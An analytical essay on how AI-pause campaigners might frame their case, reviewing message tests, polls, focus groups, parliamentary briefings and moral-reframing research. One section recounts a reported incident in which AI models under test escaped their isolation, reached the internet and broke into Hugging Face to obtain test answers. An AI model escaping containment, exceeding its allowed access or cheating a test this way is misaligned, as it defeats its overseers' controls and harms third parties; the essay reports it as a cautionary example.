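Plans for a data centre give people something much more definite to oppose. The building has an address, and residents can attend the meeting where the council decides whether to approve it. In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the founder contrasts a petition in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre, with PauseAI's march in London, which roughly 300 people joined. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because marching takes much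 longer than signing a petition. But the residents could reasonably expect their signatures to make a difference, and few people who march against superintelligence can expect the same.

Social Change Lab's explanation, according to its founder, is that people were more likely to act if the harm was happening now, if they were concerned for other people, and if they were angry. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and anxiety did not. This could explain why extinction did badly, since a text about it may frighten readers without giving them anyone to be angry with. It also fits campaigns over data centres, where residents can blame a company for their electricity bills.

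The evidence about anger is weaker than the evidence about the harms. The lab could randomly assign the text each person read, but not how angry they became, so people who anger easily about AI may already have been more inclined to sign things. Results also differ in climate research, where *Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action* reports that anxiety, guilt, sadness and hope, along with anger, predicted engagement among 31,324 American adults. The most effective of the study's 17 interventions produced negative and positive feelings together, such as anger and hope.

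Anger may also spread a petition without adding signatures. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online but doesn’t always inspire people to sign* describes research in which outrage helped petitions travel further on social media. Petitions posted with outrage did not collect more signatures, which surprised Leach, one of the researchers. A campaign that counts shares could easily mistake wider sharing for success.

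Sharing can mislead in other ways too. In an international trial of climate messages, a gloomy text about the damage from climate change increased people's willingness to share information on social media the most. But none of the messages increased support for a tree-planting scheme, which took more effort than sharing.

In a later trial by Social Change Lab, most of the messages that improved people's attitudes did not lead more of them to act. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of defending protest rights on about 3,500 British adults, with an unrelated text for comparison. All five improved attitudes towards protest rights, and three made people more willing to act. Only one increased the share of people who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP, by two percentage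 points.

That message gave examples of protests that had worked. Support for protest in Britain is broad, but 73 per cent of people think it rarely or never makes a difference, so the message may have removed the main obstacle. A different message, about companies using the courts against protesters, improved attitudes the most, so a campaign that tested its messages only with an opinion survey would have chosen that one.

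The result may not apply to AI, where campaigners have fewer victories to describe. But it suggests that people who already worry about AI need a reason to think signing will help, and that describing the danger again won't give them one. Neither the American message test nor the published British index shows how much better an extinction message would do with such a reason.

### What people prefer and what they respond to

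*Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) tested this gap outside a survey. The researchers ran a randomised trial with Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group, on more than 350,000 Facebook users. According to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026), the advertisements promoted local climate events in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Some used an urgent instruction and others a polite invitation, and the researchers also varied the pictures.

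People said they preferred the polite wording, but more of them responded to the instruction. Both results can be true because a survey measures everyone's opinion, while an advertisement's response rate depends only on the few who click. If two people in a hundred respond to an instruction and one in a hundred to an invitation, the instruction brings in twice as many people, even if most of the other 98 find it rude.

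MaxDiff asks people to predict what would move them, and those predictions can be wrong. Americans who picked messages about jobs as most compelling may be wrong about what they would do, just as Facebook users were wrong about politeness. The Facebook trial can't show whether the Americans were wrong, because it compared wordings of an invitation, not different harms. Clicking also takes little commitment, and many people who click on an event never go.

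A campaign can ignore the other 98 people if it only needs to fill a room in Cardiff. But a campaign for a pause needs majority support as well as volunteers, and some of the undecided people who scroll past an abrupt advertisement may remember it.

### Three proposed barriers to extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues think messages about extinction do badly because people avoid thinking about death, fail to grasp exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they are applying theories from other fields and have no direct experiments on AI.

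Part of their case was that three years of prominent warnings had failed to mobilise the public. The rush to join PauseAI UK after Coxon's resignation letter has since weakened that point. An insider's message in the middle of a news story is very different from a sentence in a survey, but the response is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people can't engage with the subject.

#### Avoiding the thought of death

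The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause anxiety and that people protect themselves from it by clinging to their existing beliefs. In a classic experiment, some Americans wrote about their own deaths and others wrote about watching television. All then read one essay praising the United States and another criticising it. Those who had written about death favoured the patriotic essay more strongly.

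Richard Klein and colleagues tried to repeat this experiment in the Many Labs 4 project. Seventeen laboratories tested 1,550 people, after exclusions, and found no effect, even where experts on the original research had helped to design the procedure. Supporters of the theory objected that the project had included laboratories with too few participants. Julia Haaf and colleagues reanalysed the data under many rules for whom to include, and most of the results still counted against the effect. An earlier review of 277 experiments had found a substantial effect on average, but researchers are more likely to publish positive results, which inflates such averages.

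Even if the effect exists, extinction messages could still work, because the theory predicts that frightened people will hold on to what they already believe. Someone who distrusts technology companies might become more hostile to them.

The message tests also count against this explanation. Messages about children came second in the American test, and people in the focus groups repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Weapons of mass destruction came third. In Britain, AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern. People were evidently willing to think about deaths in all these cases, so something else about extinction must put them off.

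Research on frightening messages in general is consistent with this. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers and found that such messages usually changed attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction. They worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger.

#### Misjudging exponential growth

Something that doubles every six months grows 1,024-fold (2¹⁰) in five years. A person who sees it go from 1 to 2 in the first six months and expects it to keep adding 1 every six months would predict only 11. Psychologists have found this kind of error since the 1970s, even among highly educated people who know about the bias, so the evidence for this claim is much stronger than the evidence for the one about death.

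Trippenbach and colleagues apply it to forecasts in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, so that progress keeps getting faster. People who expect steady progress will find such a forecast unrealistic, which explains why they doubt that superintelligence is close but not why they would ignore the danger of building it. Readers can accept that a machine smarter than its makers could kill everyone even if they haven't worked out when it will arrive.

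The bias should also weaken warnings about mass unemployment, because most of the predicted job losses depend on future progress too, but job warnings still came first in the American test. About two-thirds of Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so a failure to notice the speed can't be the main obstacle for most of them. A campaign can avoid the problem by describing what an AI system can do now and what the companies say they will build next, without asking people to extrapolate from a growth rate.

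#### Having nothing to compare it with

The last proposed barrier draws on the self-reference effect. People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, for example by asking whether a word describes them. The effect is well established, but it concerns memory, and remembering a message is only a small part of acting on it.

In support, Trippenbach and colleagues cite Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little when the Center for AI Safety released its statement in May 2023, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news of Raine's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. A parent can imagine losing a child far more easily than the end of humanity. But people search for whatever is in the news, and someone worried about extinction might use different search terms. Trippenbach and colleagues call the search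 data illustrative and limited.

Climate research supports a broader version of the idea. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) tested 17 interventions on 7,624 people. Those that stressed the issue's relevance to other people in participants' lives were best at getting participants to share news articles. Social Change Lab likewise found that concern for others predicted action. A message may therefore need to feature someone readers care about, though not necessarily the readers themselves.

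*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample, because it moved the public with a catastrophe that had never happened. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This reasonably defends the claim about personal experience, but not the claim about death, since millions of people chose to watch a film about being killed.

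In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the founder attributes a different account of this barrier to Trippenbach and colleagues, in which stories that motivate people need a victim to rescue and extinction leaves nobody to save. Trippenbach and colleagues don't make that argument, and it is weaker than theirs because everybody alive now could still be saved.

A campaign may be able to supply the missing comparison itself. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a test of several stories about harm from AI. Most came from news reports, but readers found an invented one the most compelling. It was about an identifiable person killed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed.

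Similarly, in the British trial, reading about AI-enabled warfare raised people's concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. Readers may find it easier to believe that AI could cause extinction once they have pictured how it could kill people. If so, an extinction message that explains how the deaths would happen could do better than those tested.

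## Making the case for extinction risk: directly, or by way of present harms

Extinction came last in both message tests, yet it is the main reason many campaigners want a pause. They can say so at the start, or begin with harms people already worry about and bring up extinction later.

### The direct case

The argument for stating the danger plainly has three premises:

1. Only a danger as large as extinction justifies a demand as large as halting AI development.
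2. People become suspicious when the danger and the demand don't match.
3. Listeners take their cue from the speaker, so a campaigner who sounds embarrassed teaches them to dismiss the danger.

Not everyone accepts the first premise, because some people would halt AI just to protect jobs. But a government could win those people over with retraining or compensation and let development continue. Anyone who wants a pause to last until AI is safe needs supporters who would not settle for such offers.

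In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares defends the other two premises. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file something like annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to talk openly about extinction and to ask for much stronger rules. The legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. A friend of Soares who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial.

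Soares drew the opposite lesson. National politicians were saying that AI regulation would help China or established companies, as though AI were an ordinary young industry. Soares thinks modest bills encourage this view, because people who expected AI to kill everyone would ask for much more than annual reports. He concedes that both friends read the same events as support for what they already believed.

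The evidence that candour works comes mostly from the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before publication, Soares and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private, perhaps mostly out of politeness, would not endorse it publicly.

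### The indirect case

The argument for starting with present harms also has three premises:

1. A pause needs support from many people who do not currently worry about extinction.
2. They are more willing to listen to someone who starts with a concern they already have.
3. Their worry, or their trust in the speaker, then carries over to the larger danger.

Sociologists call this technique *frame bridging*, which means linking a campaign's issue to a concern that another group already holds. When David Snow and colleagues introduced the term in 1986, they were mainly thinking of people who shared a movement's outlook but had not yet heard from it. But a parent who worries about chatbots may have no view on superintelligence, so a campaign has to persuade that parent as well as reach them. The third premise assumes that it can.

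PauseAI's *Core messaging and talking points* borrows from both strategies. It tells spokespeople to begin with things people have seen, such as AI writing emails or replacing customer service workers, rather than with science fiction, and then to explain that companies are building far more powerful systems. The familiar examples mainly show what AI can already do, so listeners don't have to be upset about lost jobs for this to work.

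### ControlAI's briefings in Parliament

ControlAI has raised extinction risk directly with British politicians since 2024. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them with parliamentarians and the rest with their staff. ControlAI asked the politicians to support a short statement. It opens with the fact that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and ends with a call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

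When ControlAI first showed the statement to staffers and MPs, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, and Fortune (2026) put the number above 125 at the end of July.

The word clearly did not deter politicians. But ControlAI did not give a milder briefing to a similar group, so nobody knows whether the direct one won more signatures. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues, and some of the later signatories may have followed people they trusted. Voters also played a part. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that the group's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails. García Martínez adds that sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to question existing law and want to learn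 more, as we would expect if the indirect strategy works.

The statement also asks for much less than a pause. It calls on the government to keep an existing promise to regulate. Soares's reasoning implies that such a small demand should have looked suspicious beside a warning of extinction, yet the politicians signed. ControlAI argued for a prohibition later, once the politicians understood the issue better. A campaign can therefore be candid about the danger from the start and still raise its demands gradually. ControlAI has since drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

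Results with politicians may not carry over to the public. The politicians had agreed to a meeting, and an adviser could answer their objections and choose examples to suit them. Most voters will get a headline or a leaflet. Politicians can also do more about the danger. One interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", and ControlAI now brings up next steps earlier. An MP can question a minister or speak in a debate, while a voter who asks the same thing may only hear about a petition.

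### When the public hears the argument

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts ran four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, which it describes in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again.

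In the main poll of 500 people, 20 per cent (about 100) raised their estimates, 15 per cent (about 75) lowered them and the rest did not change theirs. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If the people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to move up or down, a gap at least that large between the two groups would appear about one time in fifteen. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, and readers rated it the third most compelling.

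In some of its smaller polls, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who took part, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. The sample is small, but coin tosses would produce a split as uneven as 21 to 7 only about one time in eighty, so this result is harder to dismiss as luck than the rise in the main poll. It is bad news for campaigners, because people who hear about extinction risk in ordinary life will also hear from those who think it is nonsense.

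A longer event produced a larger change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a 35-minute conversation and raised objections, such as that models trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions.

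About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if AI companies went largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and the median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to 60–80 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them.

People new to the subject changed most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Their average rose by 12 points, as it would if each of the nine had moved up one 20-point box (9 × 20 ÷ 15 = 12). None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

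These newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they were not typical undecided voters. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of the 89 already agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and they asked again immediately after the talk, when people may have felt some pressure to agree with Soares, who was both the speaker and one of the researchers. Someone who doubts the danger could add that a higher estimate is not necessarily more accurate. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance at 5 per cent, though the question did not ask them to assume that companies went unimpeded.

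AI Impacts left the counterarguments in its study unanswered, whereas Soares could reply to Kestin's objections on the spot. That may be why estimates fell in the first study and rose in the second, although the audiences and the time they spent on the subject were also very different. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested printing a reply under each counterargument, which would be a simple way to test whether replies make a difference.

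### From executives' warnings to a real break-in

Engagious, a research firm, tested the indirect strategy in the summer of 2026. It played scripts about AI to separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script with four steps:

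1. Problems people have now, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. A recent incident in which AI models escaped from a test and hacked another company.
3. Future dangers, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Specific rules, such as government testing, compulsory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis.

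In the first round, in late July, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in place of the second step. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the hacking incident, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified and stopped dismissing the future dangers as scaremongering.

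#### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's network and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models in a system meant to isolate them, with their safeguards reduced to see the full extent of their hacking abilities. The models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

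OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" and said that AI agents could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed. The incident is a small example of what advocates of a pause fear, since the models were pursuing a goal and treated the controls as obstacles. But OpenAI had asked them to hack something, and the goal was a high test score, not power. A campaigner who leaves out these facts risks losing the listener's trust when an opponent mentions them.

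#### How much the focus groups prove

Engagious calls the effect of the new story sizeable but gives no dial scores or group sizes. Between rounds it also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe about themselves, with one that AI is dehumanising. It also added an admission that the dangers sounded like Hollywood, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. Any of these changes could have helped. To isolate the effect of the story, Engagious would have had to assign people at random to two scripts that differed only in that story.

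The executives' failure with conservatives does fit a result from the AI Impacts polls, in which the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. A commenter on the post suggested a reason that has little to do with trust. The argument gave 5 per cent as an example of the experts' estimate, while respondents had started at 24 per cent on average, so some may have adjusted towards the lower number.

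Appeals to authority are still common in the direct case. PauseAI's guide recommends quoting the companies to gain credibility, and Soares suggests asking doubters what they know that the Nobel laureates don't. ControlAI's statement opens with such an appeal, and politicians signed it. An MP who takes an unusual position may need famous names to cite when colleagues ask about it, but an undecided voter doesn't need them and may prefer to hear about something that has already happened.

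A real incident is just as useful to a campaigner who starts with extinction. Everyone in the focus groups heard about present harms first, so Engagious cannot tell whether the Hugging Face story would have worked as well without any mention of jobs or data centres.

### Whether worry carries over

The indirect strategy works only if people who worry about a present harm come to worry about losing control of AI. The British trial gives some support for this, since people who read about AI-enabled warfare became more worried about extinction than those whose text was about extinction itself. But weapons that choose whom to kill already resemble the larger danger, so the result may not extend to harms such as higher electricity bills.

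A present harm is probably a better way to introduce extinction risk if the two share a cause. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm shows that companies cannot fully control what their models do, and the same lack of control would be catastrophic with a superintelligence. Job losses show that AI can replace people, which is a step towards AI making decisions without them. A data centre's water use has almost nothing to do with control. If this reasoning is right, environmental harm would be one of the hardest places to start a conversation about extinction, even though it made British readers most willing to act.

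PauseAI has had little success winning people over through present harms. One organiser originally believed that people who joined for any reason would eventually come to worry about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral case, but gave up the idea after thinking about it for about a year. PauseAI persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI to share its material, but nobody responded. Its campaigns over copyright also attracted little attention. The organiser now thinks extinction should be at the centre of everything PauseAI does.

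Other chapters do attract people with different complaints. In comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, the director of PauseAI Australia estimated that they make up about half of its recruits, but did not say how many later changed their priorities, which we would need to know to judge the indirect strategy.

Making a danger feel close may not be enough by itself to change which policies people support. In the experiments behind *The As-If Machine* (2026), people used an AI writing tool to imagine how a distant policy risk might affect their own lives. Whether the sense of closeness changed their policy views depended on the topic.

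Some demands may win support even if worry about present harms does not carry over to extinction risk. Participants in the first Engagious round supported all six proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Talking about present harms might be enough for a campaign seeking safety tests or incident reports. Engagious did not ask the groups about halting AI development, for which advocates of the direct approach consider fear of extinction essential.

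Mentioning extinction probably doesn't make people less concerned about AI's present harms. In three experiments, Hoes and Gilardi (2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*) showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe did not reduce readers' concern about present harms. Campaigners can therefore raise both subjects, but it's unclear which should come first. A researcher could settle this by randomly assigning people to read about a present harm first, extinction first, or extinction alone, and measuring their support for a pause several weeks later.

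### Bait and switch

A group that recruits people over electricity bills and later reveals that it is mainly worried about superintelligence risks being accused of bait and switch. Starting with a familiar subject is not dishonest in itself. The people in the Engagious groups heard the whole argument in one sitting and could accept the part about jobs while rejecting the part about AI threatening humans. They would have had more reason to complain if they had volunteered for a campaign before learning its goal.

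García Martínez advises advocates not to use arguments that others can't repeat, and warns that listeners will notice if a message changes between audiences. By that standard, a campaigner can open with data centres in one town and child safety in another, as long as anyone who asks what the group wants gets the same answer. Many of the movement's strategy discussions are on public websites, so a journalist or an opponent can easily compare that answer with what campaigners tell each other. Committed supporters may have their own objections to opening with present harms.

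The direct approach can mislead people too. A campaigner who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent but talks as though it were certain is not being candid. García Martínez tells advocates to be open about how sure they are. Soares distinguishes courage, which means saying what you actually believe, from arrogance.

None of this shows how many listeners would feel deceived. Engagious did not report asking whether participants thought the script had manipulated them, and a person who feels tricked may stop coming to meetings without explaining why.

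### Deep canvassing

Da Rui and Fournes doubt that mass publicity can persuade people to take a controversial public stance. They expect this to take repeated contact with trusted people, and they want volunteers to make the case for a pause to friends and colleagues. Research on conversations between strangers suggests how volunteers might do this.

The Los Angeles LGBT Center developed *deep canvassing*, in which a volunteer knocks on a voter's door and asks for their opinion on an issue. The volunteer listens without judging, and the two share personal experiences and discuss how these relate to the issue. The volunteer then asks for the voter's opinion again.

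*Science* retracted the first famous trial of the method in 2015 after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and a colleague found strong signs that someone had invented the data. Broockman and Kalla then ran their own trial with 501 voters in Miami. Conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months, compared with conversations about recycling. The voters also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after the researchers showed them counterarguments. By contrast, counterarguments had reversed the effect of AI Impacts' short texts.

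In 2020 Kalla and Broockman published three more experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters. In the first, on immigration, canvassers who only presented arguments had no detectable effect, but those who also exchanged personal stories changed attitudes for at least four months. The change was small, at 0.08 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint between support and opposition, this would move about three people in a hundred from one side to the other (0.08 × 0.4 ≈ 0.03).

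These trials dealt with prejudice, and most people can remember being judged unfairly, but voters have no comparable memory of extinction. A volunteer could instead ask about a time when a computer made a decision that no human would explain or reverse, such as refusing a loan, and then say plainly why a much more capable system would be worse. This would start from the voter's own experience, as in the indirect strategy, without hiding what the volunteer fears. The prejudice trials cannot show whether it would work.

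Door-to-door canvassing would be slow. If 1,000 people, about as many as marched through London in November, each spent three hours on doorsteps and had four conversations an hour, they would reach 12,000 voters. If they persuaded three in every hundred, they would win over about 360. Nobody would notice so few people spread across Britain, but an MP might notice them in a single constituency, where a few hundred votes can decide an election.

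## Fitting the argument to different groups

A campaign that prints leaflets or buys advertisements has to decide in advance who gets which version of its argument, while a volunteer on a doorstep can adjust it to whoever answers. The campaign can vary the harm it names, the value it appeals to and the person who speaks. For example, a leaflet about AI companions could warn about lonely teenagers or lost privacy. It could describe the products as cruel or as a corruption of friendship. A bishop or a trade union leader could sign it.

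Naming a different harm for each group is the easiest way to adapt the argument, but it may achieve little by itself. Environmental campaigners have often presented climate change as a danger to health. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a review of research on this approach, found six studies of whether it made people more willing to live sustainably, and none detected an effect. Randomised trials generally found no difference in people's willingness to campaign either.

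### Moral reframing

*Moral reframing* means arguing for a position by appealing to the audience's values, which the speaker may not share. It builds on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Purity covers the feeling that some things are sacred and can be defiled. In American surveys, liberals put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives spread their concern more evenly across all five.

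People rarely reframe their arguments for a different audience without prompting. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2015) asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives. Only 9 per cent appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly. Conservatives did no better when asked to persuade liberals that English should be the official language.

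Reframed arguments changed some people's minds. In an experiment that Feinberg and Willer published in 2013, Americans read about environmental damage either as harm or as contamination, with pictures of things like polluted drinking water. The text about contamination made conservatives more supportive of protecting the environment and almost closed the gap with liberals. In the 2015 experiments, conservatives became more favourable to same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans. Liberals became more supportive of military spending after reading that the armed forces help poor people get ahead. These experiments measured opinions right after people read the texts, so they can't show whether the changes lasted.

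Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, the study of 31,324 Americans whose findings on emotion appeared earlier. They compared 17 short interventions with a video about tying knots. Feinberg and Willer helped write one of the interventions. Goldwert and Vlasceanu explain in the study's supplement that it described America's landscapes as pure and sacred, showed polluted air over the Great Smoky Mountains and burning sequoias, and asked people how sinful it would be to lose such places.

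This message raised financial advocacy, which combined donations with a commitment to leave banks that fund fossil fuels, by 6 percentage points overall and 7 points among Republicans. Most of the other interventions had little effect on Republicans. The Republican result could still be due to chance. It had a p-value of 0.005, but the researchers made 51 comparisons among Republicans across three kinds of advocacy, and chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a fifth of the time. However, earlier research had predicted this result, so chance is a less likely explanation.

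The purity message did about as well with the whole sample as with Republicans, so a campaign would have had little reason to send it only to Republicans. A patriotic message also did well on one measure, raising the odds of writing to a representative by 27 per cent, which would take the share who wrote from 41 per cent to about 47. A message about the economic and health benefits of climate action had no detectable effect. Goldwert and colleagues found no lasting differences two weeks later, but only a quarter of participants answered the second survey, too few to show whether the effects lasted.

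Campaigners may not need to appeal to different values to reach conservatives. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*, appeals to care and fairness also moved people on the political right, although the results relied on self-reported actions. Party may also be a poor guide to which message will work. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested messages in 63 countries in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* and found that the effects depended on people's existing beliefs about climate change.

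None of these experiments concerned AI. A campaigner could adapt the purity argument by describing superintelligence as a trespass on something that belongs to human beings, or the authority argument by saying that elected governments should make decisions now left to a few companies. But moral reframing is most useful when one side of politics rejects a cause. Majorities of both American parties already think AI is developing too fast, so the gap between them is smaller than it was on climate change.

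### The UK AI Compass

Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, tested five messages about AI on British adults. YouGov surveyed 2,911 of them in November and December 2025 for Diffusion, the research organisation that Stone runs. The analysis covers 2,774 of them after weighting, because Stone gave no weight to people who withheld their ethnicity or education.

Stone looked for groups of people who gave similar answers about AI, as Seismic had done with its segments, and settled on six. Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI* describes them:

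- *Disengaged Traditionalists* (24 per cent) are mostly over 55. They worry about AI, but fewer than a third have used it.
- *Alarmed Populists* (20 per cent) are almost all worried, and only 3 per cent trust the government to control AI.
- *Pragmatic Sceptics* (16 per cent) are highly educated and use AI a lot, but most of them worry about it.
- *Market Optimists* (16 per cent) are the only group with a majority who are excited about AI.
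- *Hopeful Regulators* (13 per cent) also use AI heavily. They are split between excitement and concern, and they want strong rules.
- *The Uncertain Middle* (11 per cent) are the closest to an undecided public. A quarter of them cannot say whether AI excites or concerns them.

Everyone heard five short recordings in random order and, after each one, rated how persuasive it was from 0 to 100. *Copyright* was an accusation that American technology firms take artists' work without payment. *Regulator* was a call for the government to let the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests AI models, switch off unsafe systems. *Workers* was a demand for employees and unions to have a say. *Long-term* was a warning that AI could surpass human intelligence, design bioweapons and escape human control. *Innovation* was a promise of better public services and growth, with rules for the most serious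 threats.

| Mindset | Copyright | Regulator | Workers | Long-term | Innovation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 69 |
| Alarmed Populists | 84 | 79 | 79 | 77 | 61 |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 83 | 77 | 77 | 71 | 66 |
| Market Optimists | 70 | 69 | 65 | 68 | 75 |
| Hopeful Regulators | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Uncertain Middle | 66 | 61 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
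| Everyone | 75 | 73 | 72 | 70 | 67 |

The Copyright message did best overall and came first, or within a point of first, with every mindset except the Market Optimists. The Long-term message was only five points behind, a better result than the focus groups would suggest. Several people in those groups dismissed the idea of losing control of AI, and one said you could just pull the plug out. But none of the five messages asked for a pause, so the scores cannot show how any group would react to one.

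People also moved a dial as they listened. Long-term averaged about 54 on the dial and 70 afterwards, and Diffusion concludes that it became more persuasive when people had time to think. Part of this rise comes from the method, because every dial started at 50, which lowered the average for the whole recording, and the later score came from a separate question.

The Workers message shows how an appeal to one group's values can put off another. It opened with a tribute to the people who built the country on factory floors and docks. Alarmed Populists gave the message 79 and Hopeful Regulators 70. In focus groups of professionals, five of nine participants rejected the opening, and a council officer in Birmingham complained that "it's written about us", not for them. An employment lawyer suggested naming people who work in call centres, hospitals, warehouses and classrooms. That would broaden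 the message's appeal without a second version, though Stone did not test the new wording.

Stone thinks messages succeed when they name who is responsible, describe a concrete harm and offer a remedy. This is plausible, but five recordings on five different subjects can't establish it. The copyright recording may have won because people care about artists, or because it called the companies' behaviour robbery. Diffusion also advises campaigners never to describe AI itself as acting. A campaign for a pause can't follow this completely, since its main concern is that AI will act in ways nobody chose, but it can still name the companies that are building systems they don't know how to control.

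The Uncertain Middle gave every message its lowest or nearly lowest score. Diffusion suggests that trying AI tools might engage this group more than any argument. But trying the tools could work against a pause, because people who have used AI are nearly three times as likely to be excited about it as people who haven't. Some of that gap may exist because enthusiasts are quicker to try AI.

### Choosing who speaks

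Stone also asked how people felt about organisations that might speak about AI. The scores below are the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one.

| Organisation | Everyone | Pragmatic Sceptics | Disengaged Traditionalists | Alarmed Populists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent regulators | +26 | +44 | +21 | +13 |
| The police | +19 | +3 | +32 | −11 |
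| Trade unions | +15 | +45 | −10 | +18 |
| AI Security Institute | −8 | −2 | −23 | −33 |
| AI companies | −24 | −49 | −40 | −73 |

A union leader would suit Pragmatic Sceptics but not Disengaged Traditionalists. Independent regulators are the only speakers in the table whom all three groups view favourably. More than half of the public had no opinion of the AI Security Institute, so its low score is partly due to how little known it is. The score for AI companies fits the reaction of the American conservatives who were unmoved by executives' warnings. But people can like an organisation without believing what it says about AI, and Stone did not test the same message with different speakers.

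None of the 48 people in the focus groups could name an individual they trusted on AI. One said there was no equivalent of Brian Cox, the physicist and television presenter. Campaigns usually use AI researchers as spokespeople, but most of the public has never heard of them.

Climate campaigners have tried using speakers from the audience's own side. For *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (2021), Matthew Goldberg and colleagues ran a month of advertisements in two congressional districts, with speakers including a retired general and an evangelical climate scientist. Republicans' understanding of climate change rose by several percentage points. The advertisements matched both the speaker and the argument to the audience, so the study cannot show how much the speakers contributed.

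#### Pope Leo XIV

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, to AI. Newsweek's *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (2026) describes the theme of the letter, *Magnifica Humanitas*, as the protection of the human person. Leo can appeal to human dignity and the sacredness of life as his own values, and he reaches people who would not read a message from an AI safety group.

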